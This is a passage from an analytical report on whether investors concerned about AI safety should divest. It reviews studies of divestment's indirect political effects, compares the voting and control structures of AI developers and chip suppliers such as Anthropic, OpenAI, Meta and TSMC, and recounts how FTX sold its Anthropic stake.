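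Small investors need large allies. Cooperation is also cheaper than acting alone because investors don't have to duplicate each other's research, as the Swiss research centre E4S (2022) points out. But what a campaign can ask for depends on what its allies will support. At the same Exxon meeting, 64 percent of votes supported a report on the company's climate lobbying, which many investors saw as a matter of good governance, while only 5 percent supported an audit of its environmental spending.

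Asking for something that outsiders can measure also helps. Kahn and colleagues found that companies with more green ownership cut their carbon emissions, which investors often talk about, but not their emissions of lead, nickel, ammonia, chromium or toluene, which investors seldom mention. Engine No. 1 asked Exxon for disciplined spending and a plan for the move to clean energy. It did not ask for a limit on oil production, so when Exxon bought Pioneer, nobody could point to a broken promise.

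The financial case may be the hardest condition to meet. BlackRock and Vanguard joined the Exxon campaign because they thought the company was wasting shareholders' money. Investors like these might well support a safety measure that protects a company from lawsuits or a costly accident. They have much less reason to support one that cuts profits to protect other people, which is often the kind safety-minded investors most want.

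## Experiments, surveys and media studies on divestment's indirect effects

Many defenders of divestment accept that selling shares barely changes their price, but expect divestment to work by making an industry easier to regulate. A law binds a company whoever owns its shares, so if divestment helped to pass one, it might not matter much that a less cautious owner had bought the shares.

### From stigma to law

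Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013), in *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*, set out this argument at length. They expected the sales themselves to do little. Of more than 1,000 funds and organisations that might have divested from tobacco, only about 80 did so substantially. They thought fossil-fuel companies faced a much greater threat from stigma, a label that makes people see an organisation as deeply flawed.

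In their account, a campaign starts with small share sales by religious groups and public health bodies. Universities and cities follow, and then the campaign spreads abroad and to the largest pension funds. As the company becomes stigmatized, suppliers, customers and job applicants start to avoid it, and politicians don't want to be seen with it. Investors with no moral objection come to expect new taxes or restrictions, so they pay less for the shares.

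Such expectations can move a price much further than the sales do. Take a share that pays $10 a year for ever and costs $100. If investors come to believe there is a 20 percent chance of a tax that would halve those payments, the share is worth

0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $50 = $90

That fall of 10 percent is more than 200 times the fall implied by Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate for ordinary divestment. But the 20 percent is only an illustration, and the argument works only if divestment itself changed investors' minds.

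Ansar and colleagues list outcomes for nine earlier campaigns but name laws or taxes for only four: alcohol, tobacco, Darfur and South Africa. They give no political outcome for adult services, gambling, nuclear power or biotechnology, and they say most arms companies escaped disapproval. This record is weaker than their claim that campaigners won restrictive laws in almost every case they reviewed, from adult services to Darfur.

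The order of events also fits their argument poorly. They count a 1969 American cigarette law among the results of stigma, but date the tobacco divestment campaign from the 1980s. In the mid-1990s, regulation helped cause divestment. Several public pension funds sold tobacco shares partly because the Food and Drug Administration had moved towards stricter rules in 1994, which made the companies' profits less certain. South Africa fits the argument better. In 1980, American churches pledged to pull $250 million out of banks with ties to the country, and in 1986 Congress restricted loans and exports to it. But sporting and cultural boycotts were also putting pressure on South Africa, and nobody has separated their effect from that of divestment.

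Companies can also escape stigma without giving up the business that caused it. Disapproval of Philip Morris fell after it expanded into food, even as it strengthened its position as the world's leading cigarette producer. A technology company that earns most of its money from search or advertising might protect its AI laboratory from stigma in the same way.

Ansar and colleagues warned campaigners that divested shares would quickly pass to neutral investors, who might be less willing than the sellers to press companies about the environment.

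### What happened in the newspapers

Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman tried to measure part of divestment's political effect. They analysed about 42,000 articles on climate change published in 300 newspapers between 2011 and 2015, according to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*. They were looking for a "radical flank effect", in which an extreme demand changes how people see moderate ones, either making them look reasonable or discrediting them by association. The radicals in this case were the divestment campaigners of 350.org and its founder, Bill McKibben.

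Schifeling and Hoffman used software to map which people, organisations and issues appeared together in the coverage, and scored each one by how central it was. The method involves eigenvectors, as Roberts (2017) notes in *The McKibben effect*. In measures of this kind, an issue scores highly if it is linked to other issues that score highly:

score of an issue ∝ sum over linked issues of (strength of link × linked issue's score)

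A carbon tax would therefore score higher if articles about the main themes of the climate debate began to mention it.

Until the second half of 2012, the divestment campaign was at the edge of the map. It moved sharply towards the centre in 2013, and milder ideas moved with it. Scores for traditionally liberal climate issues rose by 97 percent on average, and the score for a carbon tax rose by 134 percent. The campaign and the liberal issues slumped from late 2014 to mid-2015 but stayed more central than they had been at the start.

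Naomi Klein's 2014 book *This Changes Everything*, which blamed capitalism for climate change, was also radical but changed the debate much less than divestment did. Schifeling and Hoffman suggest that this is because people in business could discuss divestment in terms of financial risk, which they couldn't do with an attack on capitalism. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single comparison.

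The scores measure attention, not support. An article attacking a carbon tax can raise the tax's score as much as one praising it, and Congress passed no carbon tax in those years. Other events could also explain some of the rise. Severe weather and carbon pollution were two of the issues that became more central. Hurricane Sandy hit New York in October 2012, as the divestment campaign was taking off. The following June, President Obama announced a plan to limit carbon pollution from power stations. Roberts adds that the American debate was unusual because one of the two main parties rejected almost any climate policy.

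Supporters also claim that the campaign revived the environmental movement, especially among young people, as Quigley and colleagues note in their report for the University of Cambridge. Newspaper articles can't test that claim. *Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?*, a review of the wider research by Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues (2020), concluded that investors' indirect effects on companies lacked empirical support, but found good support for the effects of shareholder engagement.

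### What investors will pay for

Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues (2025), in *The moral preferences of investors*, designed an experiment to distinguish investors who sell to change the world from those who sell because they don't want to own something harmful. The first group should care what happens after the sale, including who buys, but the second has no reason to.

Participants received $2 to bid for shares in invented companies. Each share paid a known dividend. Some companies also gave part of their profit to a charity, and others took money from the charity and gave it to the shareholder. After each bid, a computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid more than that bought the share at the drawn price. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the share is worth to you. Participants first had to pass a quiz on the rules, and 369 of the first 448 did.

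In one version, the charity gained or lost the money whether or not the participant bought the share. In the other, the money moved only if the participant bought it. The best bids are

donation happens anyway: bid = dividend + (α − β) × donation

purchase causes donation: bid = dividend + α × donation

A participant values each dollar that the charity gets from a company at α if they own the company and at β if they don't. Someone who cares only about the charity has equal α and β, so they would pay nothing extra in the first version. Someone who cares only about owning a good company has a β of zero and bids the same in both versions.

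Participants bid essentially the same in both. They valued each dollar that a company gave to charity, or took from it, at about 61 cents. Multiplying the sums by five made no difference, and neither did letting participants donate directly, although a donation would have helped the charity and an overpayment for a share went to the experimenters. In a later sample of college graduates who said they used stock-trading platforms, Bonnefon and colleagues found a faint sign that participants cared about consequences. The sums were still only a few dollars, and people might think harder when investing their pensions.

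People choosing between more realistic investments behaved similarly. *Do Investors Care About Impact?* (Heeb et al., 2023) found that choosing any of the sustainable investments made investors feel good. They would pay substantially more for a sustainable investment, but not significantly more for one that did more good. This was true even of investors who specialised in having an impact. When investors saw several sustainable investments side by side, they paid more for those that did more good than the others, but the absolute amount of good still made no difference.

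Investors may also be wrong about how much good they do. Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025), in *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, asked what a €10,000 green investment achieves. The median private investor thought it would offset 10 percent of an average person's carbon footprint. The median academic expert said 2 percent, and the experts' most common answer was zero. Private investors who learned what the experts thought were willing to pay less, so investors aren't wholly indifferent to impact. Perhaps they want to believe they have some effect, without caring much about its size.

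These investors resemble the owner in Darmouni and Zhang's model who stops minding a power station's emissions once someone else owns it. They might sell even when their votes were doing some good. But their distaste for owning harmful companies makes a boycott more durable than Broccardo and colleagues' model implies, because people who don't want to own a tobacco company will stay away even if the boycott changes nothing.

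### Whether clean investing replaces political action

Tariq Fancy, formerly BlackRock's chief sustainable investing officer, has called sustainable finance a dangerous placebo. If people who choose clean investments feel they have done their part, they may stop supporting laws that would do more. Divestment would then undermine the political change its defenders hope for.

*Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 2,051 people in Switzerland in May 2023, shortly before a referendum on a climate law. Participants chose between two real funds for an investment of 1,000 Swiss francs, and ten of them, drawn at random, later received the proceeds. One group learned that one of the funds was a climate fund, while the other saw only ordinary financial details. In the first group, 76 percent chose the climate fund, compared with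 30 percent in the second.

Everyone could then donate to the campaign for or against the law. After subtracting donations to the opponents, the group with the labelled fund gave the law's supporters an average of 35.1 francs, and the other group gave 31.2. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction to what Fancy feared. Kölbel, Ramelli and colleagues (2026), in *Green Investing and Political Behavior*, repeated the experiment in Britain with similar results. The two countries together showed a small positive effect on support for climate policy, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Does green investing reduce political support for green policy?* (2026).

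This is good evidence against the placebo theory, at least over a few minutes and for a single choice, but much weaker evidence for the stigma argument. The experiment measured whether investors themselves became more supportive of a law, while the stigma argument depends on other people changing their minds after hearing about a sale.

Owning fossil-fuel shares slightly increased people's support for climate action in one trial, which is evidence against the concern that keeping shares might also bias owners against regulation. *Seeing Green* (Hanlon, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial of 3,806 American adults, some of whom received $50 or $100 of energy shares to hold and trade for six weeks. Support rose by 0.057 standard deviations among those who started with fossil-fuel shares, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and by 0.089 standard deviations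 among those who started with renewable energy shares. Part of the overall effect remained eight months later.

Hanlon and colleagues think the participants learned more about the industry because they had money in it. They followed more financial news and became better at judging which companies polluted most. But $100 was about 5 percent of the median participant's readily available savings. An early employee whose family has most of its wealth in one AI developer has a much stronger reason to dislike a law that would slow it down.

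Political events also affect how people invest, which makes it harder to tell whether divestment influences politics. Ceccarelli, Ramelli and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Responsible Investing in the Political Context*, found that investors put less money into green investments on average after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, because they expected lower returns. Those who strongly disapproved of his climate policies put in more, apparently to make up for what the government wasn't doing. If divestment pledges and new laws appear in the same years, both may be responses to the same political events.

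### The same dispute about AI

People worried about AI risk debated this on an online forum in August 2026. One participant thought divestment was far too small to matter during an investment boom, when AI was creating trillion-dollar companies and some of the fastest-growing products ever, and would have been sorry to see safety organisations spend time on it. Another replied that unprofitable, unpopular industries are easier for governments to regulate, so every small push in that direction helps. The first participant agreed about the direction but thought the effect would be negligible.

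The defender answered that even a tiny reduction in risk is worth having if everyone might die. But stakes that high also raise the value of whatever else the investor could do with the money. A second sceptic planned to keep an index fund that included AI companies, because larger savings would leave more time for safety research and for calling members of Congress. This sceptic pointed out that the effect on regulation isn't proportional to the amount an investor sells. A bill either passes or fails, so a slight fall in the industry's popularity changes the outcome only if the vote is close.

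The defender and the second sceptic disagreed less about the finances than it first appeared. The defender accepted that an ordinary investor's trades in existing shares have little direct effect, and saw divestment mainly as a signal, most useful when it comes from funds that supply new capital. They still disagreed about how other investors respond. The second sceptic expected a company that gets less from one investor to raise more from others, while the defender thought investors follow each other, so one refusal would discourage the next. Becht and colleagues' finding that widely shared pledges lowered share prices across a whole industry gives the defender some support, but only for pledges that many people hear about.

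The history of tobacco supports half of the defender's claim about regulation. Ansar and colleagues show that cigarette companies' cash flows grew strongly from 1995 to 2012, while the industry faced lawsuits, taxes and smoking bans. Governments could restrict it because it was unpopular, even though it was very profitable. An investment boom therefore doesn't make AI laws impossible, though it does mean campaigners can't count on divestment to make the industry poorer first.

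Schifeling and Hoffman's work is the closest to the defender's argument, since it suggests that a demand to divest can draw attention to milder proposals, which for AI might include compulsory safety tests. But a carbon tax was a marginal idea in American newspapers before the campaign began, and a proposal that is already prominent has less attention to gain. The Swiss and British experiments suggest that selling AI shares wouldn't make investors lose interest in regulation. None of the experiments on what investors will pay for measured any effect on a law.

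No study has isolated the effect of divestment on AI law or on public opinion about AI. Researchers could begin with a survey that randomly assigns people to two groups. One group would be told that a university had sold its AI shares over safety, and the other that it had made the same criticism publicly but kept its shares. Both would then be asked about a proposed safety law. If the two groups gave the same answers, the university could have had the political effect of selling while keeping its shareholder votes.

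## Who holds the votes at AI developers and their suppliers

A company's charter determines how many votes a university gives up by selling its AI shares. At Microsoft, every share carries one vote and nobody has a majority. At Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, a small group or a single person can outvote everyone else. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the whole board, whatever the other shareholders want.

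### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Its prospectus set out five classes of share for the November 2026 listing:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders personally | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
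| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

The trust's power is separate from the founders' 50.1 percent. The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three, according to a Reuters article that appears in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). The founders have a majority of the votes in that election, so they normally choose all three directors, and public investors can't elect anyone without them.

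Anthropic's seven founders vote their special share as a group. Any four of them can decide how to cast it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). New Class A shares don't dilute it, so Anthropic can keep selling stock to the public without the founders losing their majority.

They also each own about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together, their Class A shares made up roughly a tenth of the company before the offering. Outsiders therefore probably hold no more than about 45 percent of the general vote.

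### What 1 percent of Class A is worth in votes

Suppose a safety-minded investor sells 1 percent of all the Class A shares. The buyers receive

1% × 49.9% = 0.499% of the general vote

Buyers of Class A shares receive no say over the trust's four directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that, before the listing, Reuters expected Anthropic to be worth $1.5 trillion. At that value, 1 percent of the company would have cost $15 billion, and 1 percent of Class A somewhat less.

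The other Class A holders can't decide a vote while the founders agree with each other. If they all voted for an independent safety audit and the founders used their special share to vote against it, the proposal would lose by 49.9 percent to 50.1. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that they generally can't affect the result of a shareholder vote or an election of directors "regardless of how they vote".

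Some shareholders don't control the votes attached to their shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) cites contracts filed with the prospectus in which two charities gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, permanent authority to vote their shares. Keeping the shares therefore doesn't preserve a vote of their own for those charities.

Shareholders' right to sue may be more useful than their votes. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue if they think the directors have failed to balance profit against the public purpose. They need to own 2 percent of the company or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, that is about 24,100 Anthropic shares, which many pension funds could afford. Winning would be difficult, because the law protects directors who had no conflict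 of interest and made an informed decision that a sensible person could approve. Still, a fund that sells its shares loses this right, and an indifferent buyer is unlikely to use it.

Shareholders can also influence companies without controlling them, as environmentally minded pension funds seem to have done on emissions. Anthropic's managers might likewise listen to a large shareholder they could easily outvote, but because of the Class A votes, they would have no reason to fear that shareholder.

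### When outside votes would count for more

If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the special share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A proposal that wins 60 percent of Class A then wins 60 percent of the whole vote, and someone with 1 percent of Class A effectively has 1 percent of the total instead of half a percent.

The founders should seldom deadlock while all seven remain, because they can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless at least one abstains. If one founder leaves, the other six could deadlock more easily by splitting three to three. Even in a deadlock, selling a 1 percent stake would change the result only if the Class A vote was also very close.

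The founders' share can also lapse, which Lichtenberg reports will happen once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Founders can part with 98 percent of their shares and keep a say in the vote, so giving away the 80 percent that all seven have pledged would not be enough to end their membership. Reuters reported in September, from an early copy of the filing, that founders' successors also count towards the minimum, which could keep the special share in force for much longer.

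After the special share lapses, 1 percent of Class A would carry 1 percent of the general vote. Public investors could then elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose, but not all at once. The board would divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, so a hostile buyer would have to win elections in several years. The trust's share has no expiry date, and the trust would still choose the majority of the board.

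A Class N share has no vote, but when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, it generally turns into a Class A share, which gives the buyer a vote.

Suppose there are 10 billion Class A shares, and a business partner sells 500 million Class N shares to the public. The buyers then hold 500 million of 10.5 billion Class A shares, or about 4.8 percent. That gives them about 2.4 percent of the general vote:

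500 million ÷ 10.5 billion × 49.9% ≈ 2.4%

The founders' share of the general vote stays at 50.1 percent, but the existing Class A holders lose a little. Someone who owned 1 percent of the class before the sale now has 0.475 percent of the general vote, down from 0.499 percent.

Share sales could create many new votes at Anthropic. Rijo reports that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12 percent. Google is another large holder. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. If the fund sold them to pay for charitable work, the buyers would gain new votes. A sale at Anthropic can therefore give votes to a new owner, mainly when the seller had none, but the new owners still couldn't outvote the founders.

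Amazon and Google have leverage over Anthropic even without votes. According to Rijo, some of their funding depends on the company reaching milestones, and Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets. Such targets could push Anthropic to grow faster regardless of who votes. If Google sold its shares, the buyers would get votes but would not necessarily take Google's place in the funding agreements.

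### Who can overrule the trust

The trust is supposed to protect Anthropic's public purpose from people who want the company to put profit first. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. In October 2026 they were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. The trustees choose their own successors.

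AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such power in the charter that was in force shortly before the listing. Under that charter, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

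Anthropic published that agreement with its prospectus on October 26. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. This makes the employees' Class E shares important, even though they carry no economic rights. Public investors can't initiate an override, and selling Class A shares doesn't make one more likely.

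An employee's choice of job could matter more. According to Rijo, Anthropic's employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a rival. A researcher who does so, whether cautious or reckless, therefore gives up a vote over the trust's future, even if they keep all their ordinary shares.

The trust can also weaken itself by leaving seats empty. As loops pointed out, it had filled only three of its four board seats in early October. The board had three other directors, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break most ties. The trust's directors therefore could not have outvoted the rest, even though the trust controlled the board on paper.

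Commentators disagree about how much the trustees do. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. But according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic says in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Both accounts could be true if the trust acts through its directors. The pre-listing charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which would give the trustees time to press the board to object. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If so, the trust might not stop a dangerous project even if nobody overrules it.

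### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI also separates financial stakes from control, but gives control to a non-profit. In October 2025, it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation then owned about 26 percent, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. Later fundraising has probably reduced all the original holders' percentages.

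The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group through special rights to appoint and remove every director, and these rights don't depend on the size of its stake. A shareholder who sells a 1 percent stake gives the buyer a claim on profits but no power to choose the board. Microsoft can't choose the board either, despite its much larger stake.

The foundation checks investors more than it checks OpenAI's leaders, since most of its directors also sat on the company's board after the reorganisation. The foundation's safety and security committee, whose chair sat only on the foundation's board, can require the company to halt the release of a model. That committee probably matters more to a safety-minded investor than who the shareholders are. A stock market listing could bring new share classes and change these rights, so investors will need to check OpenAI's final charter.

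### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet, Google's parent, has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of Class B, which gave them slightly more than half of all votes in 2025. Class A had about 40 percent, so selling 1 percent of that class would transfer about 0.4 percent of the vote. Investors who own only Class C shares have no votes to transfer.

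Mark Zuckerberg had about 61 percent of Meta's votes in 2025, although he owned about 13 percent of the company. Outsiders had most of the remaining 39 percent. An investor who sells 1 percent of Meta's ordinary shares therefore gives up about 0.4 percent of the vote, and Zuckerberg can still defeat any proposal on his own.

At both companies, the founders can lose control by selling their shares. A Class B share normally becomes a one-vote share when its owner sells it to an outsider, so a large sale by Zuckerberg would shift voting power to the buyers and the other shareholders. Anthropic's founders can sell or give away their personal shares much more freely, because the single Class F share keeps its 50.1 percent of the votes.

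xAI, which develops the Grok models, no longer has its own shareholders. It is part of SpaceX, and its investors now own stock in a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet access. Reuters reported that SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Elon Musk and that its filing showed he could retain control of the board. A shareholder who sells because of xAI's safety record hands the buyer a small stake in all of these businesses and no realistic means of overruling Musk on any of them.

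### Companies where nobody has a majority

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia each give one vote per ordinary share. The largest holders of Microsoft and Nvidia are index fund managers, mainly Vanguard and BlackRock. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, owned less than 4 percent of it in 2025. Jeff Bezos was Amazon's largest shareholder, with a little under 10 percent.

One percent of the shares in these companies carries 1 percent of the votes, and a slightly larger share of the votes cast when some shareholders don't vote. Turnout in Exxon's 2021 board election was 72 percent, so a 1 percent holder who voted would have cast about 1.4 percent of the votes. Outsiders won seats in that election because the big index managers backed them. Selling such a stake could change the result of a similarly close contest, though those same managers would probably buy some of the shares.

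The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. Its one large state-linked shareholder, Taiwan's National Development Fund, owned about 6 percent of the company in 2025 and had a representative on the board. Foreign investors own most of the rest, many of them through American depositary receipts.

Taiwanese law makes it easier for a minority to elect a director. Each share has as many votes as there are seats, and a shareholder can give all of them to one candidate. The shareholding that guarantees one seat is just over

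1 ÷ (number of seats + 1)

TSMC's shareholders elected ten directors in 2024, so about 9.1 percent of the voting shares would have guaranteed one seat. A 1 percent holder has about a ninth of that. If several large funds planned to back a candidate who cared about AI safety and one of them sold its shares, the others might have too few votes to elect the candidate.

A shareholder vote at a supplier influences AI less directly than a vote at a developer would. TSMC and Nvidia decide which chips to make and whom to supply, but not whether Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model. Microsoft and Amazon also build their own models, so their boards have some direct control over AI safety, but neither board runs the developers it has invested in. Investors who sell ordinary shares give up the most voting power at the companies with the least direct control over many of the decisions that worry safety-minded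 investors.

The percentages below for listed companies other than Anthropic are from 2025, and for OpenAI the control arrangement is the one from its reorganisation that year:

| Company | Who controls it | Outside votes | What one more seller changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders on general matters; the trust for most board seats | At most 49.9 percent on general matters | 1 percent of Class A carries 0.499 percent; no outcome changes while the founders agree |
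| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | None in choosing directors | The buyer gets a financial stake but no say over the board |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, with just over half | Slightly less than half | 1 percent of Class A carries about 0.4 percent; Class C carries none |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 61 percent | About 39 percent | 1 percent of Class A carries about 0.4 percent |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Musk | Too few to take control of the board | Almost nothing while Musk keeps control |
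| Microsoft | Nobody has a majority | Nearly all | 1 percent of the votes, which could decide a close contest |
| Amazon | Nobody; Bezos had just under 10 percent | Roughly 90 percent | 1 percent of the votes |
| Nvidia | Nobody; Huang had less than 4 percent | More than 95 percent | 1 percent of the votes |
| TSMC | Nobody; a state fund had about 6 percent | About 94 percent | About a ninth of the votes that guarantee one seat |

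### What founder control protects

Founders with a majority of the votes can refuse to do something profitable because they think it is dangerous. Anthropic's leaders have restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model that was particularly powerful in cybersecurity, and decided not to develop image and video generators so that they could put more computing power into research and safety. Shareholders who wanted faster growth might have objected. The founders' special share prevents a less cautious buyer of Class A stock from reversing decisions like these. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the company's leaders from outside shareholders.

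The same votes protect founders from shareholders who are more cautious than they are. For years, Meta resisted investors who raised concerns at its annual meetings about children's safety. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Nobody can know whether Meta would have acted sooner if those investors had been able to outvote Zuckerberg, but his majority let him prevail however many other shareholders they persuaded.

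Investors in founder-controlled technology companies haven't done badly so far. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who studied American technology companies that have listed since 1980. In the three years after listing, those with several share classes returned about 19 percentage points more than similar stocks, while those with one class returned 2.4 points less. Founder control may not have caused the better returns, since founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes. High shareholder returns also aren't evidence that a company was careful with other people's safety.

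Anthropic's founders have also set limits on how cautious they will be alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company would accept outside evaluators but would slow its development only if the rest of the industry did too. He thinks Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. An outside shareholder who still wanted Anthropic to slow down would need to persuade four founders, or persuade the trust to appoint directors who agreed.

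Earlier investors had a better opportunity to affect this. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that, before the listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting share. Investors that had already sold their stakes, as the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX did in 2024, had no part in that decision. A cautious shareholder who stayed might have voted for the proposal to protect the founders from pressure for profit, or against it because nobody can be sure how seven people will use a majority of the votes over the next few decades.

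## What happened when safety-minded investors bought, refused or gave up AI shares

When FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, sold its Anthropic stake in 2024, it had to name the buyers in court documents. The documents are an unusually clear record of where a large holding in an AI developer went, since sellers rarely learn who bought their shares.

### Who bought FTX's shares

FTX paid $500 million for about 8 percent of Anthropic. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supported effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and includes many people who worry about AI. After FTX collapsed in 2022, the managers of its bankruptcy estate had to sell its assets to repay customers.

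In March 2024, the FTX estate agreed to sell 29.5 million Anthropic shares, two-thirds of its stake, to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. The price was about $30 a share.

| Buyer | Shares (millions) | Approximate price | Part of this sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIC Third International Investment, Abu Dhabi | 16.6 | $500 million | 56% |
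| Jane Street, a trading firm | 3.3 | $100 million | 11% |
| Funds managed by Fidelity | 1.5 | $45 million | 5% |
| 21 others, including the Ford Foundation | 8.1 | $240 million | 27% |

Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that ATIC is associated with Mubadala, an investment fund tied to the Abu Dhabi government. FTX's estate later sold its last 15 million Anthropic shares at the same price per share, raising more than $452 million. Bitcoinist names the venture capital fund G Squared as the largest buyer, with about 4.5 million shares. The two sales raised roughly $1.34 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid.

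CNBC's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* reports that Anthropic's executives refused Saudi money, citing national security. Co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei had the right to challenge buyers but did not plan to challenge Mubadala. The Block attributes the refusal to FTX, but its source is the CNBC report, which attributes it to Anthropic.

### What the buyers gained

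Most of the buyers probably cared less about AI risk than Bankman-Fried said he did. Trading firms and asset managers buy shares to make money, and Abu Dhabi is also trying to build its own AI industry. But by the time of the sale, Bankman-Fried had lost control of the shares to an estate that had to raise money for creditors and had no reason to consider AI safety. It is hard to call any of the buyers less cautious than the estate, and the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, may well have been more cautious.

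CNBC reports that these shares had no votes, so the sale transferred no voting power over Anthropic. Abu Dhabi's $500 million bought about 2.7 percent of the company's equity at the $18.4 billion valuation used for the sale. FTX could not have used votes to restrain Anthropic before the sale. If the buyers later influenced the company, they must have done so in some other way, such as through private talks or the promise of more money.

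The sale therefore doesn't support the claim about control, even though more than half of the shares went to a fund tied to an authoritarian government. It much better illustrates MacAskill's worry about who receives the profits. Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, about 52 times its valuation in the FTX sale (Anthropic, 2026). It had issued many new shares since the sale, so earlier investors owned a smaller percentage of it. If Abu Dhabi's fund kept its shares and the new ones halved its percentage, its $500 million would have grown to about $13 billion. A safety-minded owner could have spent that money on research. FTX's customers had a better claim to the shares than any charity did, but an investor who sold by choice in 2024 would have given up the same gain.

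### Choosing a buyer

Anthropic could refuse Saudi money because it was a private company whose founders had a say in who invested. Private companies often require shareholders to get permission before selling, or to offer their shares to existing investors first. A safety-minded seller can use such rules to look for a suitable buyer, much as Shell can choose who buys an oil field from it.

These checks have limits. CNBC reports that brokers were offering part of FTX's stake through special purpose vehicles, companies that pool several investors' money into a single holding. A founder who approves the vehicle may know little about the people behind it. The founders may also object to different buyers than a safety-minded seller would. Anthropic's stated concern about Saudi Arabia was national security, but a buyer who raises no such concern could still want the company to build more powerful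 models as fast as possible.

A listed company mostly can't screen its shareholders, so once a private developer lists, its early investors largely lose the chance to influence who replaces them. The American government can still block some foreign investments on security grounds, and a company can limit what its shareholders control, as Anthropic has done with its founders' voting share.

### Anthropic's decision to seek Gulf money

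In a leaked July 2025 message, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. In *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, Kurko (2025) described the plan as an ethical reversal. Amodei had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

Anthropic's CEO sought funding from authoritarian regimes because he thought the company would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier of AI without Middle Eastern money, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest. He accepted that the investment would enrich dictators and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it", but he thought a business could hardly run on the principle that "No bad person should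 ever benefit from our success".

Qatar's state investment fund joined a $13 billion funding round that Anthropic announced in September 2025. In February 2026, MGX, a technology investor backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of seven firms that led or co-led a $30 billion round, and Qatar's fund invested again. Anthropic did not say how much each investor paid. Investors in the February round together bought only about 8 percent of the company, so MGX must have bought less than that.

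Anthropic seems to have dropped its objection to Gulf money to attract new owners, rather than because existing owners demanded it. The change came a year after the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala bought shares in 2024, as the claim would predict. But Anthropic's founders had already been willing to accept Mubadala as a shareholder, and Amodei said the policy changed because the company needed capital.

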